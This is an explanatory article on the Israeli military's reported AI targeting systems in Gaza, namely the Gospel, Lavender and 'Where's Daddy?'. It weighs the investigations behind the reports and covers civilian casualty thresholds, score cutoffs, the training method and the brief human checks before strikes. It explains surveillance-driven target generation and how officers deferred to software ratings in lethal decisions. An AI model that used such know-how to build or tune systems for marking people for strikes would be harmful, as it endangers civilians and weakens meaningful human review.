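# Civilian casualty thresholds set by commanders and AI target generation in Israel's war in Gaza

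## The reports, their sources and the targeting process they describe

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian armed movement that governed the Gaza Strip, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. The attackers took roughly 250 hostages to Gaza. Within hours, Israel began bombing the territory, home to some 2.3 million people, and it later sent in ground forces. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions in the first seven weeks, more than in the next eight months combined, according to *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation by Kingsley and several colleagues (2024). Gaza's health ministry recorded more than 15,000 deaths in the first two months, a count that does not separate civilians from fighters.

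From November 2023 onward, journalists reported that the Israeli military was using artificial intelligence to find places and people to bomb. One system they described, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, marks individuals as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. The same journalists reported that commanders set civilian casualty thresholds in advance and changed them as the war went on. A casualty threshold is the maximum number of expected civilian deaths at which a given level of command may approve a strike on a given class of target. The threshold was lower for a junior operative than for a senior commander, such as the head of a battalion or brigade.

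In all of these accounts, commanders set the casualty threshold by giving orders to people. Kingsley and his colleagues traced the wartime number to an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. An intelligence source quoted in the earliest investigation described a "general directive" on which targets officers could strike. According to the reports, software proposed targets, tracked people to their homes and helped estimate how many civilians were inside a building. No report shows that anyone entered the threshold as a setting in the Gospel or Lavender, or that software blocked a strike whose expected toll was too high.

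### The investigations

+972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news website, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published the first detailed account, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, on 30 November 2023. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed seven people who were working or had worked in Israeli intelligence, some of them in the air force or in military intelligence, and who had taken part in operations in Gaza. The article also draws on Palestinian testimony, data from Gaza and official Israeli statements. Some of what his intelligence sources told him concerns earlier wars. One security official who described how officers used to treat expected civilian deaths had served in previous operations, and he prefaced his remarks on the current war with "to my understanding".

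Evidence that the Gospel exists also comes from sources other than these seven people. The military's spokesperson had described the system in a statement on 2 November 2023. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had told the Israeli news site Ynet about an AI-based "machine" that produced 100 new targets a day during the fighting of May 2021.

Abraham's sources sorted the targets into four rough groups: ordinary military targets such as rocket launchers and weapons stores; tunnels; high-rises and public buildings, which the military calls "power targets"; and the family homes of suspected operatives. One source said planners used to assume that residents would leave power targets before a strike and that no civilians would die. The reporting on casualty thresholds mostly concerns family homes, where the military expected to find the target and his relatives together.

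Lavender became public about four months later, on 3 April 2024. Abraham's report, *‘Lavender’* (2024), again for +972 and Local Call, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had worked first-hand with AI-generated targets. Four of them supplied the figure of 37,000 people whom Lavender had marked at one stage, and two described the casualty threshold for junior operatives in the first weeks. Abraham shared the accounts with the Guardian before publication. The Guardian judged them fit to print, but its own article drew on the same six officers and no new witnesses.

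The New York Times investigation followed on 26 December 2024 and had by far the broadest sourcing. Its reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. They also reviewed dozens of military records and checked the text of orders with officers who knew their content. Most interviewees were anonymous because the military barred them from speaking publicly. The reporters usually state how many people support a finding. Seventeen supported the finding that the military used a crude model to estimate civilian deaths, at least eight said that checks on targets varied between units, and three said that some units treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient proof. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, a note by Airwars, a London-based monitor of civilian harm, records that the Times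 also used Airwars data to show the effect of the change in policy.

The most recent testimony comes from *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered at the Venice film festival on 10 September 2026. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026), the directors explain that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years, at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv. According to the film's Hebrew website, some of the soldiers worked in fire control. The soldiers feared retaliation by the state, so the directors concealed their identities.

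The documentary's title, *NAZA*, is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, and soldiers use it for the expected civilian deaths in a strike. Abraham told Reuters that a strike could sometimes be "500 NAZA", as The Jerusalem Post reported in *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*. The military denies ever approving a strike that risked 500 civilian lives, as Ben Kimon (2026) reported in Hebrew for Ynet.

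### How far the accounts corroborate one another

Abraham wrote both +972 investigations and co-directed the film. The Guardian, which had early access to the Lavender testimony, also produced *NAZA*. The directors write that they published some of the film's testimony almost immediately in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. According to their statement in La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), the festival's page for the film, many of its revelations appeared in the months after the October attack. The groups of seven, six and 24 witnesses may therefore overlap and can't be added up to 37. The directors don't give the number of shared witnesses, and outsiders can't work it out because all of them are anonymous. A detail that appears in both the Lavender article and the film may well come from one officer.

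The Times is the main independent check on Abraham's reporting. Some of its interviewees may also have spoken to him, and its reporters credit +972 with first describing how some units relied on Lavender. But they also had far more other sources, as well as documents.

The two lines of reporting agree closely on the casualty threshold. One of Abraham's sources put the limit for junior operatives at 20 civilians and another put it at 15, while the order that the Times described allowed up to 20. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, put it at about 15 based on soldiers' testimonies, according to an article that the NZ Herald carried in the same week as the Times investigation. The military acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but maintained that its methods were lawful. The claim that commanders raised the threshold at the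 start of the war is among the best supported in this reporting.

The two reports agree less about Lavender. The officers Abraham interviewed described a system that rates almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100. The Times, citing 16 soldiers and officials, described Lavender as one of several long-standing databases that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. Both descriptions could be true if the military stored the results of a rating system in a database. The Times did not report the rating scale or the figure of 37,000, so those details come only from Abraham's sources.

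Commentary by outside experts adds little here because they depend on the same press reports. *Gaza: Israeli Military's Digital Tools Risk Civilian Harm*, an analysis of the military's software, attributes its description of one tracking tool to media accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

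The obvious weakness of these accounts is that the speakers are anonymous. The military objected that it could not verify who the witnesses were, the Israeli outlet Arutz 7 reported. Fabian (2026), in a Hebrew commentary for the news site Zman Yisrael, faulted the film for dubious sources, missing context and a lack of investigative rigour. An outsider cannot confirm a speaker's post, or whether he saw an order himself or heard about it from a colleague. But many of these soldiers were describing their own part in killing civilians, which people do not usually invent. The accounts deserve more weight where a speaker describes his own work than where he generalises about the army as a whole.

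### The steps of a planned strike

The bombardment included planned strikes as well as aircraft and artillery fire in support of ground troops. The reporting on thresholds is mainly about the planned strikes. The investigations agree on the main steps in a planned strike on a person, but differ over how carefully officers carried them out.

The process starts when an analyst or a system nominates a person or a place as a target. In earlier wars, officers worked through a "target bank", a database of several hundred militants and locations that analysts had researched beforehand. In October 2023 the air force went through much of this list within days, 11 officers and officials told Kingsley and his colleagues, and intelligence units turned to automated tools to find more targets. With Lavender, nomination depends on a score cutoff, the rating above which officers treat a person as a suspected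 operative. Lowering the cutoff adds people to the target list. The casualty threshold is a separate number that limits how many bystanders a strike on each target is allowed to kill.

Generated targets then go through human review before anyone approves a strike. Reported checks ranged from listening to a man's phone calls until he spoke about his role in Hamas to spending about 20 seconds confirming that the target was male. The military says that an analyst independently examines every target. Officers must also know where the person is. According to Abraham, a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?" alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home.

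Officers then need a collateral damage estimate, the military's forecast of how many civilians the strike will kill. Five of the sources for the Gospel investigation said that this number appears in the file the military keeps on each potential target. In the early weeks of the war, officers often took it from a statistical model that reduced the number of a building's prewar residents by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have fled. Against junior operatives, the military usually used unguided bombs that brought down the whole house, three of Abraham's sources said, so the forecast came close to a count of everyone thought to be inside.

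An officer compares the estimate with the casualty threshold. The military speaks of "degrees" of collateral damage. One source said that under the directive "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every target file that listed five or fewer expected civilian deaths. The Times described four levels in Israeli protocols: Level Zero allows no risk to civilians, and Levels One, Two and Three allow up to 5, 10 and 20 civilian deaths.

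Under Level One, the officer needs special permission to strike a house whose file lists eight civilians. If the high command moves to Level Two, he can approve the same strike himself. A cumulative cap instead limits the total number of civilians that all strikes in a period may put at risk. The high command imposed a daily cap of this kind on 8 October 2023 and removed it two days later.

When a commander decides whether to approve a strike, the law of war's proportionality rule forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. The test depends on what the commander could expect beforehand, not on how many people die, and the rule sets no numerical limit. The casualty threshold determines which officer may approve a strike, but no officer may lawfully approve one that violates the rule, even if the expected casualties are below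 the threshold.

Kingsley and his colleagues describe a formal procedure in which a group of officers, often including a military lawyer, is usually meant to analyse each strike plan. Strikes near a sensitive site such as a school needed a senior commander's consent. Abraham's sources said that nobody weighed strikes on junior operatives case by case once the estimated civilian casualties fell below the threshold. The military replied that it assesses each target individually.

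The strike could come hours after officers located the target. One source told Abraham that officers had determined that a man was at home at 8 p.m., and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

In earlier wars, intelligence staff carried out a bomb damage assessment after a strike on such a target. They checked whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to bereaved relatives' phone calls. Abraham's sources said the military dropped this step to save time when the target was a junior operative whom the AI had marked. Eleven officers told the Times that even when the military did review a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilian dead, which made it almost impossible to find out whether the estimates had been accurate.

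## How the Gospel and Lavender generated targets

Finding targets used to be slow. Analysts at Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had to support each entry in the target bank with at least two independent sources and keep it up to date, according to a Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald republished. Yossi Sariel, who took command of the unit in February 2021, believed software could do much of this work. He argued this in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book he wrote during a sabbatical at the US National Defense University and published in 2021 as "Brigadier General Y.S."

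Sariel argued that an army at war can never produce enough targets per day, however many people it assigns to the job. He called this a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. He proposed a "target machine" that would search phone contacts, photographs, social media connections and battlefield reports for signs that someone belonged to an armed group. People would choose the signs at first, and the software would later find more. Sariel expected the machine to produce tens of thousands of targets, with people still deciding whether to attack. The book doesn't name Lavender, but +972 Magazine found the description similar. It shows that Sariel, who ran Unit 8200, wanted target lists of this size well before the war.

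### The Gospel

The Gospel draws on a store of intelligence that the military calls "the pool". The pool holds intercepted calls and messages, satellite and drone images, social media data, and lists of phone numbers, known contacts and chat groups. Hundreds of separate algorithms search this material, many of them for something specific. Engineers trained one to scan thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide where they had dug to bury rockets. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Analysts query the combined results through the Gospel, which returns the coordinates of a suspected tunnel, rocket or other site. If an analyst accepts the recommendation, a senior officer adds it to the target bank, according to the NZ Herald.

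The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) described the Gospel in broadly similar terms. In a public statement, it said the system combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to look into. It also said the military first used the system in an operation in 2021.

The Gospel's targets include private homes, which are the most disputed part of its output. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the system automatically recommends strikes on homes where suspected operatives live. They said senior Hamas figures go into the tunnels as soon as fighting starts, but the system made it possible to find the homes of relatively junior operatives. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, suggests that the software links a person who already interests the analysts to a place, which in Gaza would probably be the family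 home. This is an outsider's inference, and less is known publicly about how the Gospel works than about how Lavender does. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* considers it unlikely that the Gospel is as sophisticated and autonomous as press reports imply. The Post's account partly supports this, since it describes the system as a collection of many narrow tools rather than one powerful model.

Some of those tools made mistakes that their users could not easily see. An internal audit found that software for processing Arabic misunderstood important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, as code for a bomb, and the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. Analysts could open the information behind a prediction, but former officials told the Post that the reports senior commanders received did not show whether a finding came from a person or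 an algorithm.

The best-known figures about the Gospel's output predate the war and come from a 2023 Ynet interview with Kochavi, the former chief of staff. He said the military generated 100 targets a day during the 11-day operation in May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza in earlier times. This 730-fold increase compares slow periods with a wartime rate, which the military reached with a new targeting division of several hundred soldiers as well as the software. A Unit 8200 commander gave a more modest figure for the same operation, saying that data science had helped to hit 450 targets, the NZ Herald reported. Israel struck about 1,500 targets in total in those 11 days.

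### Lavender

The clearest public account of Lavender's method is a February 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science and AI, who described a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this tool was either Lavender or a system built on the same technology.

The method is called positive unlabeled learning. Developers start with "positive" examples, people the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group. Everyone else is "unlabeled" because the military has not determined whether they belong to one. The software identifies characteristics the suspects share and searches the rest of the population for people who also have them.

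With this method, the developers have no list of confirmed civilians, only a pool of unlabeled people. Most are civilians, but some are operatives whom Israel has not yet identified. The developers therefore can't easily measure how often the software flags a civilian by mistake unless people check a sample by hand. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the military didn't know who the junior operatives were, because it had not routinely tracked them before the war. Lavender had to find these men by their resemblance to operatives Israel already knew about, who may have behaved quite differently.

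The data come from mass surveillance of most of Gaza's residents. Sariel's book mentions "hundreds and thousands" of features that could raise a person's rating, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People familiar with Lavender told the Post that it used these features, and that appearing in Hamas files could also raise a score. Some of these signs, such as moving house, probably became much less useful once the war began, because the fighting had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza by late November 2023, according to the UN.

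Abraham's sources said that Lavender rates people from 1 to 100, and the Post's sources described a similar percentage score. The military says that Lavender is only a database. A rating of 80 does not necessarily mean an 80 percent chance that someone is an operative. Lecture slides obtained by +972 show the software rating people by how closely they resemble known militants. To convert these ratings into probabilities, the military would have to compare them with cases in which it knew whether the person was an operative.

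The reports differ on when Lavender was developed. Abraham writes that the military developed it to create human targets in the current war. The Post dates it to 2020, and the tool described in the presentation was first used in Gaza in 2021. The military may have adapted an existing system after October 2023, which would fit with what Abraham's sources said, that Lavender had previously been only an auxiliary tool.

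### The score cutoff

In a 2023 talk at Tel Aviv University, a Unit 8200 official known publicly as Colonel Yoav described the tool. He said his staff ranked the results and then set the score cutoff, and he stressed that people made the final decisions.

Officers changed the rating cutoff during the war. B. told +972 Magazine that when they ran out of people with high enough ratings on a given day, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant pressure to produce more targets and said that people shouted at his team for them. He gave no cutoff values and did not say who authorised each change.

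The same officer explained that 37,000 was the peak number of people marked, and that the total changed all the time because it depended on where the military set the threshold. The peak equals about 1.6 percent of Gaza's population and exceeds Israel's estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so the difference of 7,000 is not a count of errors. The 37,000 figure counts people whom officers could consider for a strike, not strikes carried out.

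Lowering the cutoff makes the list longer and less accurate. Consider a hypothetical city of 2,000 operatives and 98,000 civilians, where the software gives high ratings to most of the operatives and very few of the civilians.

| Score cutoff (invented example) | Operatives marked | Civilians marked | Total on the list | Civilians as share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 9% |
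| 80 | 1,400 | 600 | 2,000 | 30% |
| 70 | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 | 60% |

At a cutoff of 70, the software wrongly marks fewer than 3% of civilians, but civilians still outnumber operatives on the list because the city has 49 civilians for every operative. Each time the cutoff is lowered, the added names also include a higher share of civilians than the names already on the list. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 900 people, of whom 500 are civilians, and lowering it again to 70 adds another 2,000, of whom 1,800 are civilians.

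An error rate measured at one cutoff doesn't apply at a lower one. Abraham's sources said an internal check had found that about 10 percent of the people marked had been marked in error. If officers later lowered the cutoff, as B. described, the error rate on those days was probably higher.

### False matches

Some of Lavender's mistakes came from comparing how people communicate. Police officers, civil defence workers and relatives of militants could have contacts and habits similar to an operative's, sources told +972 Magazine. The training data made this worse. A source who had worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers among the examples, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. As a result, the software gave higher ratings to other people with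 similar civilian jobs and contacts. A stricter cutoff could not fully correct this, because someone who closely resembled a civil defence worker might score very high.

Officers also used a broader definition of an operative at times, B. said, and the system then flagged police and civil defence personnel who posed no real danger to soldiers. Another source asked whether the term covered a man who helped Hamas without drawing a salary, or one who had left the organisation. Whoever labels the training examples has to answer such questions first, and their answers affect every rating the system gives.

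In other cases the military applied one man's rating to another. Sources described residents who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people who used a phone that had once been his. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", and that this happened often. A higher cutoff would do little to prevent such cases. If the rating is based on the phone's history, it stays high no matter who carries the phone.

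At least some units could detect when a phone had changed hands. A soldier told the Post that they obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. He said the matches seemed accurate. But a correct match confirmed only the man's identity, and some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether he was still an active member of Hamas.

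B. defended the system despite these faults, telling Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His point is reasonable, since angry and exhausted people also choose wrong targets. But a mistake in the training data can affect ratings across the whole population, whereas a soldier's mistake affects the cases he handles.

### "Where's Daddy?"

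Surveillance systems could automatically link each person Lavender marked to a home address. "Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at a time. It alerted officers when a marked man came home, and the targeting officer then marked the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not establish further technical details.

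According to +972 Magazine, officers at first entered several thousand names on the tracking list: members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had taken part in the 7 October attack. Within weeks, they added everyone Lavender had marked. One source said that these included some minors. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One of them added about 1,200 people in a single day, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. He said the decision had made sense to him at the time but was, in retrospect, a serious one. Officers could therefore increase the number of strikes by adding people to the list, without changing the score cutoff.

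The timing of the alert raised the number of civilians present. An operative at home in the evening is with his family, and other families may live in the same building, while one at a rocket launcher or in a command post is mostly among other fighters. An officer whom Abraham calls A. gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. He said the ten would usually be women and children, so most of the people killed were women and children. A. also said that the military bombed operatives at home "as a first option" because it was easier than attacking them during military activity.

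Abraham's sources agreed with the military that Hamas runs tunnels under hospitals and schools and keeps military assets near civilian buildings. They considered the strikes on homes a separate matter, because no military activity was taking place in most of these houses. According to the UN, 6,120 of the people killed in the first month of the war, more than half of the total, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures cover every kind of strike, so they don't measure how many people died after a tracking alert.

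The alert could also be wrong. Phone networks estimate a handset's position from the cell towers it can reach, and Human Rights Watch judges neither this method nor a phone's GPS data accurate enough on its own for a strike on a particular person. People in a war also swap, lend and lose their phones. Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported for Reuters that officers in the documentary *NAZA* said the military gathered data from thousands of hacked phones, and that the words "daddy's home", picked up from a child's phone, were enough to trigger an airstrike. Those words are better evidence that the father is home than a position estimated from cell towers, but they also indicate that at least one child is probably there with him.

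### The demand for targets

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put pressure on the military similar to what B. described. About 48 hours into the war, Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, told ministers that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi answered that the military did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets." He told Halevi to bring down buildings and bomb with everything he had. The Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth published this account, and *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) retells it.

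Anzalone (2025), in *Netanyahu Demanded the IDF Bomb Homes Without Intelligence*, attributes the story to the journalist Nahum Barnea and gives the figure as 1,500 targets a day. At that rate, two days would have produced 3,000 targets, but the military's spokesperson counted only 2,687 in the first five days. Ben Daniel's version, in which 1,500 was the total so far, fits the military's count much better.

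Halevi was describing the same shortage of targets that Sariel had written about. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force, carrying out 100 to 200 strikes a day, ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in the 2014 war and ten days in the 2021 war. In 2023 it kept striking at a much higher rate, and the military said it had hit 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November.

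| Campaign in Gaza | Length in days | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| From 7 October 2023 | first 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Ben Daniel argues that AI delivered what the government wanted and the old procedures could not. The timing partly supports him. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that once the target bank ran low, the Gospel quickly supplied hundreds more targets. On 2 November 2023 the military said the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, according to the NZ Herald.

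How much "helping" covers is unclear, and software was not the only reason for the increase. The military had decided to treat every member of Hamas's armed wing, regardless of rank, as a target in his own home, as it had previously done only with senior commanders. That decision created tens of thousands of potential targets before software had identified any of them. About half of the targets in the first five days were high-rises and public buildings, a category the military had been bombing since 2014. One member of the targeting division told Abraham, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Without automation, though, intelligence staff could hardly have found so many junior operatives in a few weeks.

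### Newer systems

The Gospel and Lavender appear to still be in service. The IDF's statement about them, updated on 19 October 2026, describes both in the present tense. Press reports describe newer software that the military has used in its wars with Iran and with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement. Most public information about these systems comes from Israeli officials, who have reason to praise them.

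The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Israeli officials described a new, classified AI platform that searches data from street cameras, payment systems and other sources for clues to the movements of Iran's leaders. It seems to serve a similar purpose to "Where's Daddy?", but for a far smaller and more senior group.

In Lebanon, the Israeli military uses "Active Horizon", a system that a reserve intelligence unit developed to find and strike new targets quickly instead of relying on a target bank that analysts prepared in advance. The military sometimes strikes within 30 minutes of detecting a target, according to This Is Beirut's *Israeli Military Reveals ‘Active Horizon’ Rapid Targeting System* (2026), which cites an April announcement by the military. The targets include Hezbollah's fighters and financial infrastructure.

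Another system, LOCHEM, prioritises Iranian targets and helps coordinate waves of strikes, according to an interview with the head of the military's AI unit, summarised in All Israel News' *AI boosted Israeli Air Force capabilities during Iran war*.

The military has also set up an AI division called Bina, which took part in an operation for the first time in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Ynet's *The first AI war?*. According to the same article, Microsoft cut off Unit 8200's access to some of its cloud services in September 2025 after finding that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Systems like Lavender depend on such surveillance data. The military has begun to use AI agents, programs that carry out complex tasks on their own alongside human operators. A senior official quoted in Ynet's *Shaping the new battlefield* said that some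 were already in use in systems he did not identify.

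## What people checked before a strike was approved

Names on Lavender's list were proposals that an officer had to accept before anyone could plan a strike. The process for accepting them changed a great deal in October 2023.

In earlier wars, the military used the term "human target" for a senior operative it was prepared to kill at home, even with civilians nearby. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that an officer first had to "incriminate" him. This meant cross-checking the evidence that he held a senior position in Hamas's armed wing, finding his address and phone numbers, and establishing in real time when he was at home. The list had a few dozen names, so staff could check each case individually.

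Five people told the Washington Post that a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate each target before it entered the target bank. John Merriam, a US Army lawyer who studied Israeli targeting in 2015 at the Israeli military's invitation, gave a similar account in *Inside IDF Targeting* (2023), published on Articles of War, a law-of-war blog hosted at the US Military Academy at West Point. He wrote that lawyers from the Israeli military's International Law Department reviewed every target that planners proposed, checking whether it was a lawful military objective and whether the strike raised proportionality concerns. Merriam was describing general practice and had no inside information about the strikes that had just begun.

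### The approval to rely on Lavender

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected, and found that it had correctly identified a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Because of that result, Abraham's sources said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. If the software rated a man as a militant, officers were to treat the rating more or less as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had selected him or read the intelligence behind the rating. The military denies that this was ever its policy.

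For junior operatives, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, usually from his voice. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their armed wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. B., the senior officer who had defended Lavender's statistical approach, told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checked dozens every day and had "zero added value as a human". He said his team had checked more thoroughly at first but stopped doing so after finding that Lavender was usually right.

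Listening for a man's voice could reveal that an operative had given his phone to his wife or sister, but not that he had given it to another man, which B. considered the most common error. It also could not reveal that Lavender had mistaken a male police officer for a militant.

According to Abraham's sources, the army knew that so little supervision would miss such faults. One said that mistakes "were treated statistically". By his account, officers went ahead without being sure about the individual because the results were acceptable on average. Another defended the practice, arguing that in war there is no time to incriminate everyone and that verification was worth an officer's time only if the target was a senior commander. This makes sense as a way to ration staff, but it also means that officers checked least carefully when a strike had the least military value, and so the weakest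 justification for killing anyone nearby.

It is less certain how widely officers worked this way, since the figure of 20 seconds comes from B. alone. The Post's sources said analysts took from three minutes to five hours to vet a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender. Two of them said the military used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier told the Post that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration. Another person said that at certain times officers only had to confirm that the target was male. This matches what Abraham heard, although the same person may have spoken to both reporters.

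Kingsley and his colleagues also found that some elite intelligence units had time to look for a few senior figures, while units attached to the infantry divisions had very little time to find tens of thousands of low-ranking fighters. Software commonly flagged calls from a phone that seemed to be near its owner's home, and Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to work out whether the wanted man was there. Six officers said the databases sometimes contained outdated information.

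Three officers said some units relied on Lavender alone. The military told the Times that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. But five officers said many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day, which gave everyone involved a reason to let names through. The officers' accounts are good evidence that some units did very little checking during some weeks, but they don't show that the whole military worked like this.

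### The arithmetic of a short check

Spending 20 seconds on each name, one person would need about 206 hours to review the 37,000 that Lavender had marked at its peak. The Post reported that the military's "target factory" had about 300 soldiers working around the clock early in the war. The table divides the work equally among 300 people.

| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Time per person if 300 share the work |
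|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds (B.'s figure) | 206 hours | 41 minutes |
| 3 minutes (the Post's shortest) | 1,850 hours | about 6 hours |
| 5 hours (the Post's longest) | 185,000 hours | 617 hours |

Spending five hours on every name would have kept all 300 soldiers busy for more than seven weeks at twelve hours a day. A staff shortage can therefore explain why the military did not investigate everyone thoroughly. But it doesn't explain well why a check could be as short as 20 seconds, since spending three minutes on every name would have taken each soldier less than one shift. These estimates are rough because the soldiers also vetted the Gospel's targets and officers elsewhere reviewed names too.

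B.'s own workload also suggests that either many other officers were checking names or many names never reached a reviewer. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, the checks took him 20 minutes a day, and he would have needed about 20 months to get through the list by himself.

An error rate of 10 percent across the same list comes to 3,700 people. The exact size of the sample behind that rate isn't public, but if staff checked 300 people, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or some 2,500 to 5,000 people.

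A bigger problem is that Abraham's account leaves unclear what the checkers counted as correct. He writes that they tested a person's affiliation with Hamas, but he also describes the remaining 10 percent as people outside its armed wing. Hamas ran Gaza's ministries and police, so a clerk could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian whom it was unlawful to target. If the checkers counted any affiliation as correct, the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10 percent. They could also compare Lavender's results only with other intelligence, which may itself have been wrong.

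The number of strikes can't be worked out from the 206 hours or the 3,700 people, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. Abraham's sources disagree about how long the mass strikes on junior operatives lasted. An officer he calls E. said they took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If so, the approval to rely on Lavender came just as they were ending. Another source said officers began tracking everyone Lavender had marked only when ground brigades entered Gaza, which was later. B. said "we took out thousands of people" but gave no total. At a 10 percent error rate, about 100 of every 1,000 men attacked because Lavender had marked them would have been marked by mistake.

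### Later chances to stop a strike

Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at West Point, argued in Articles of War's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that critics had taken the 20 seconds out of context. He wrote that reviewing Lavender's output is only one of the steps professional armed forces take to verify a target. According to the military, a higher-ranking intelligence officer must approve the analyst's finding before planners consider a strike.

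Schmitt had no first-hand knowledge of how the military used the systems, and he wrote six months before the Post and the Times published their investigations. He found it "especially troubling" that some analysts reportedly accepted whatever the software produced.

In *NAZA’s allegation of a system*, an opinion article for the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva, Grobman (2026) makes a similar case against the documentary. He writes that its witnesses, one of whom calls himself a "small cog", watched surveillance data and casualty estimates on screens. He argues that they could be truthful without knowing what a commander weighed before giving the order.

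The American researchers Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further in *What is Human in Judgment?*, where a footnote calls the early reports of decisions made within seconds "likely incorrect". They cite the Post investigation, Dwoskin (2024), *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. That article describes reviews lasting up to five hours, but also strikes without any corroboration and periods when being male was enough. It is evidence that the short check was not universal, but it hardly shows that the short check never happened. The researchers add that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. This fits the account of Abraham's sources, who said the army had accepted 90 percent accuracy and then dropped further checks.

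Schmitt and Grobman are right that people spent more than 20 seconds on a strike. Other staff tracked the man and estimated how many civilians were with him. B. himself said permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", as The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* noted. Whether the later stages could make up for a weak first one depends on what people examined at each stage.

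Several witnesses worked close to the process of estimating civilian harm, and the estimates stopped some strikes. C., an intelligence officer who used several of the automated programs, said the only question about a junior target was whether the expected civilian harm was low enough to attack the building. B. said that when commanders lowered the casualty threshold for a time, his team found it much harder to attack because whole families were at home.

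The estimate covers only the other people in the house, because officers have already decided who the target is. If Lavender marks a civilian by mistake, the estimate will include his wife and children but not him, because he is counted as the militant. The stage meant to limit civilian deaths therefore can't detect a mistaken identity, and each such mistake makes it undercount expected civilian deaths by at least one.

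The witnesses reveal least about the legal advice stage. RUSI considers it unlikely that a lawyer rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were, and its commentary suggests that lawyers may only have confirmed that the predicted deaths fell within the accepted number. RUSI infers this from the volume of strikes, but testimony from A., who served in a target operation room, gives it some support. He said the International Law Department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so high a number of civilian deaths. On his account, lawyers approved the number in advance for a whole class of targets. A lawyer who looked at a single strike would still have depended on the analyst's file to know whether the man was an operative.

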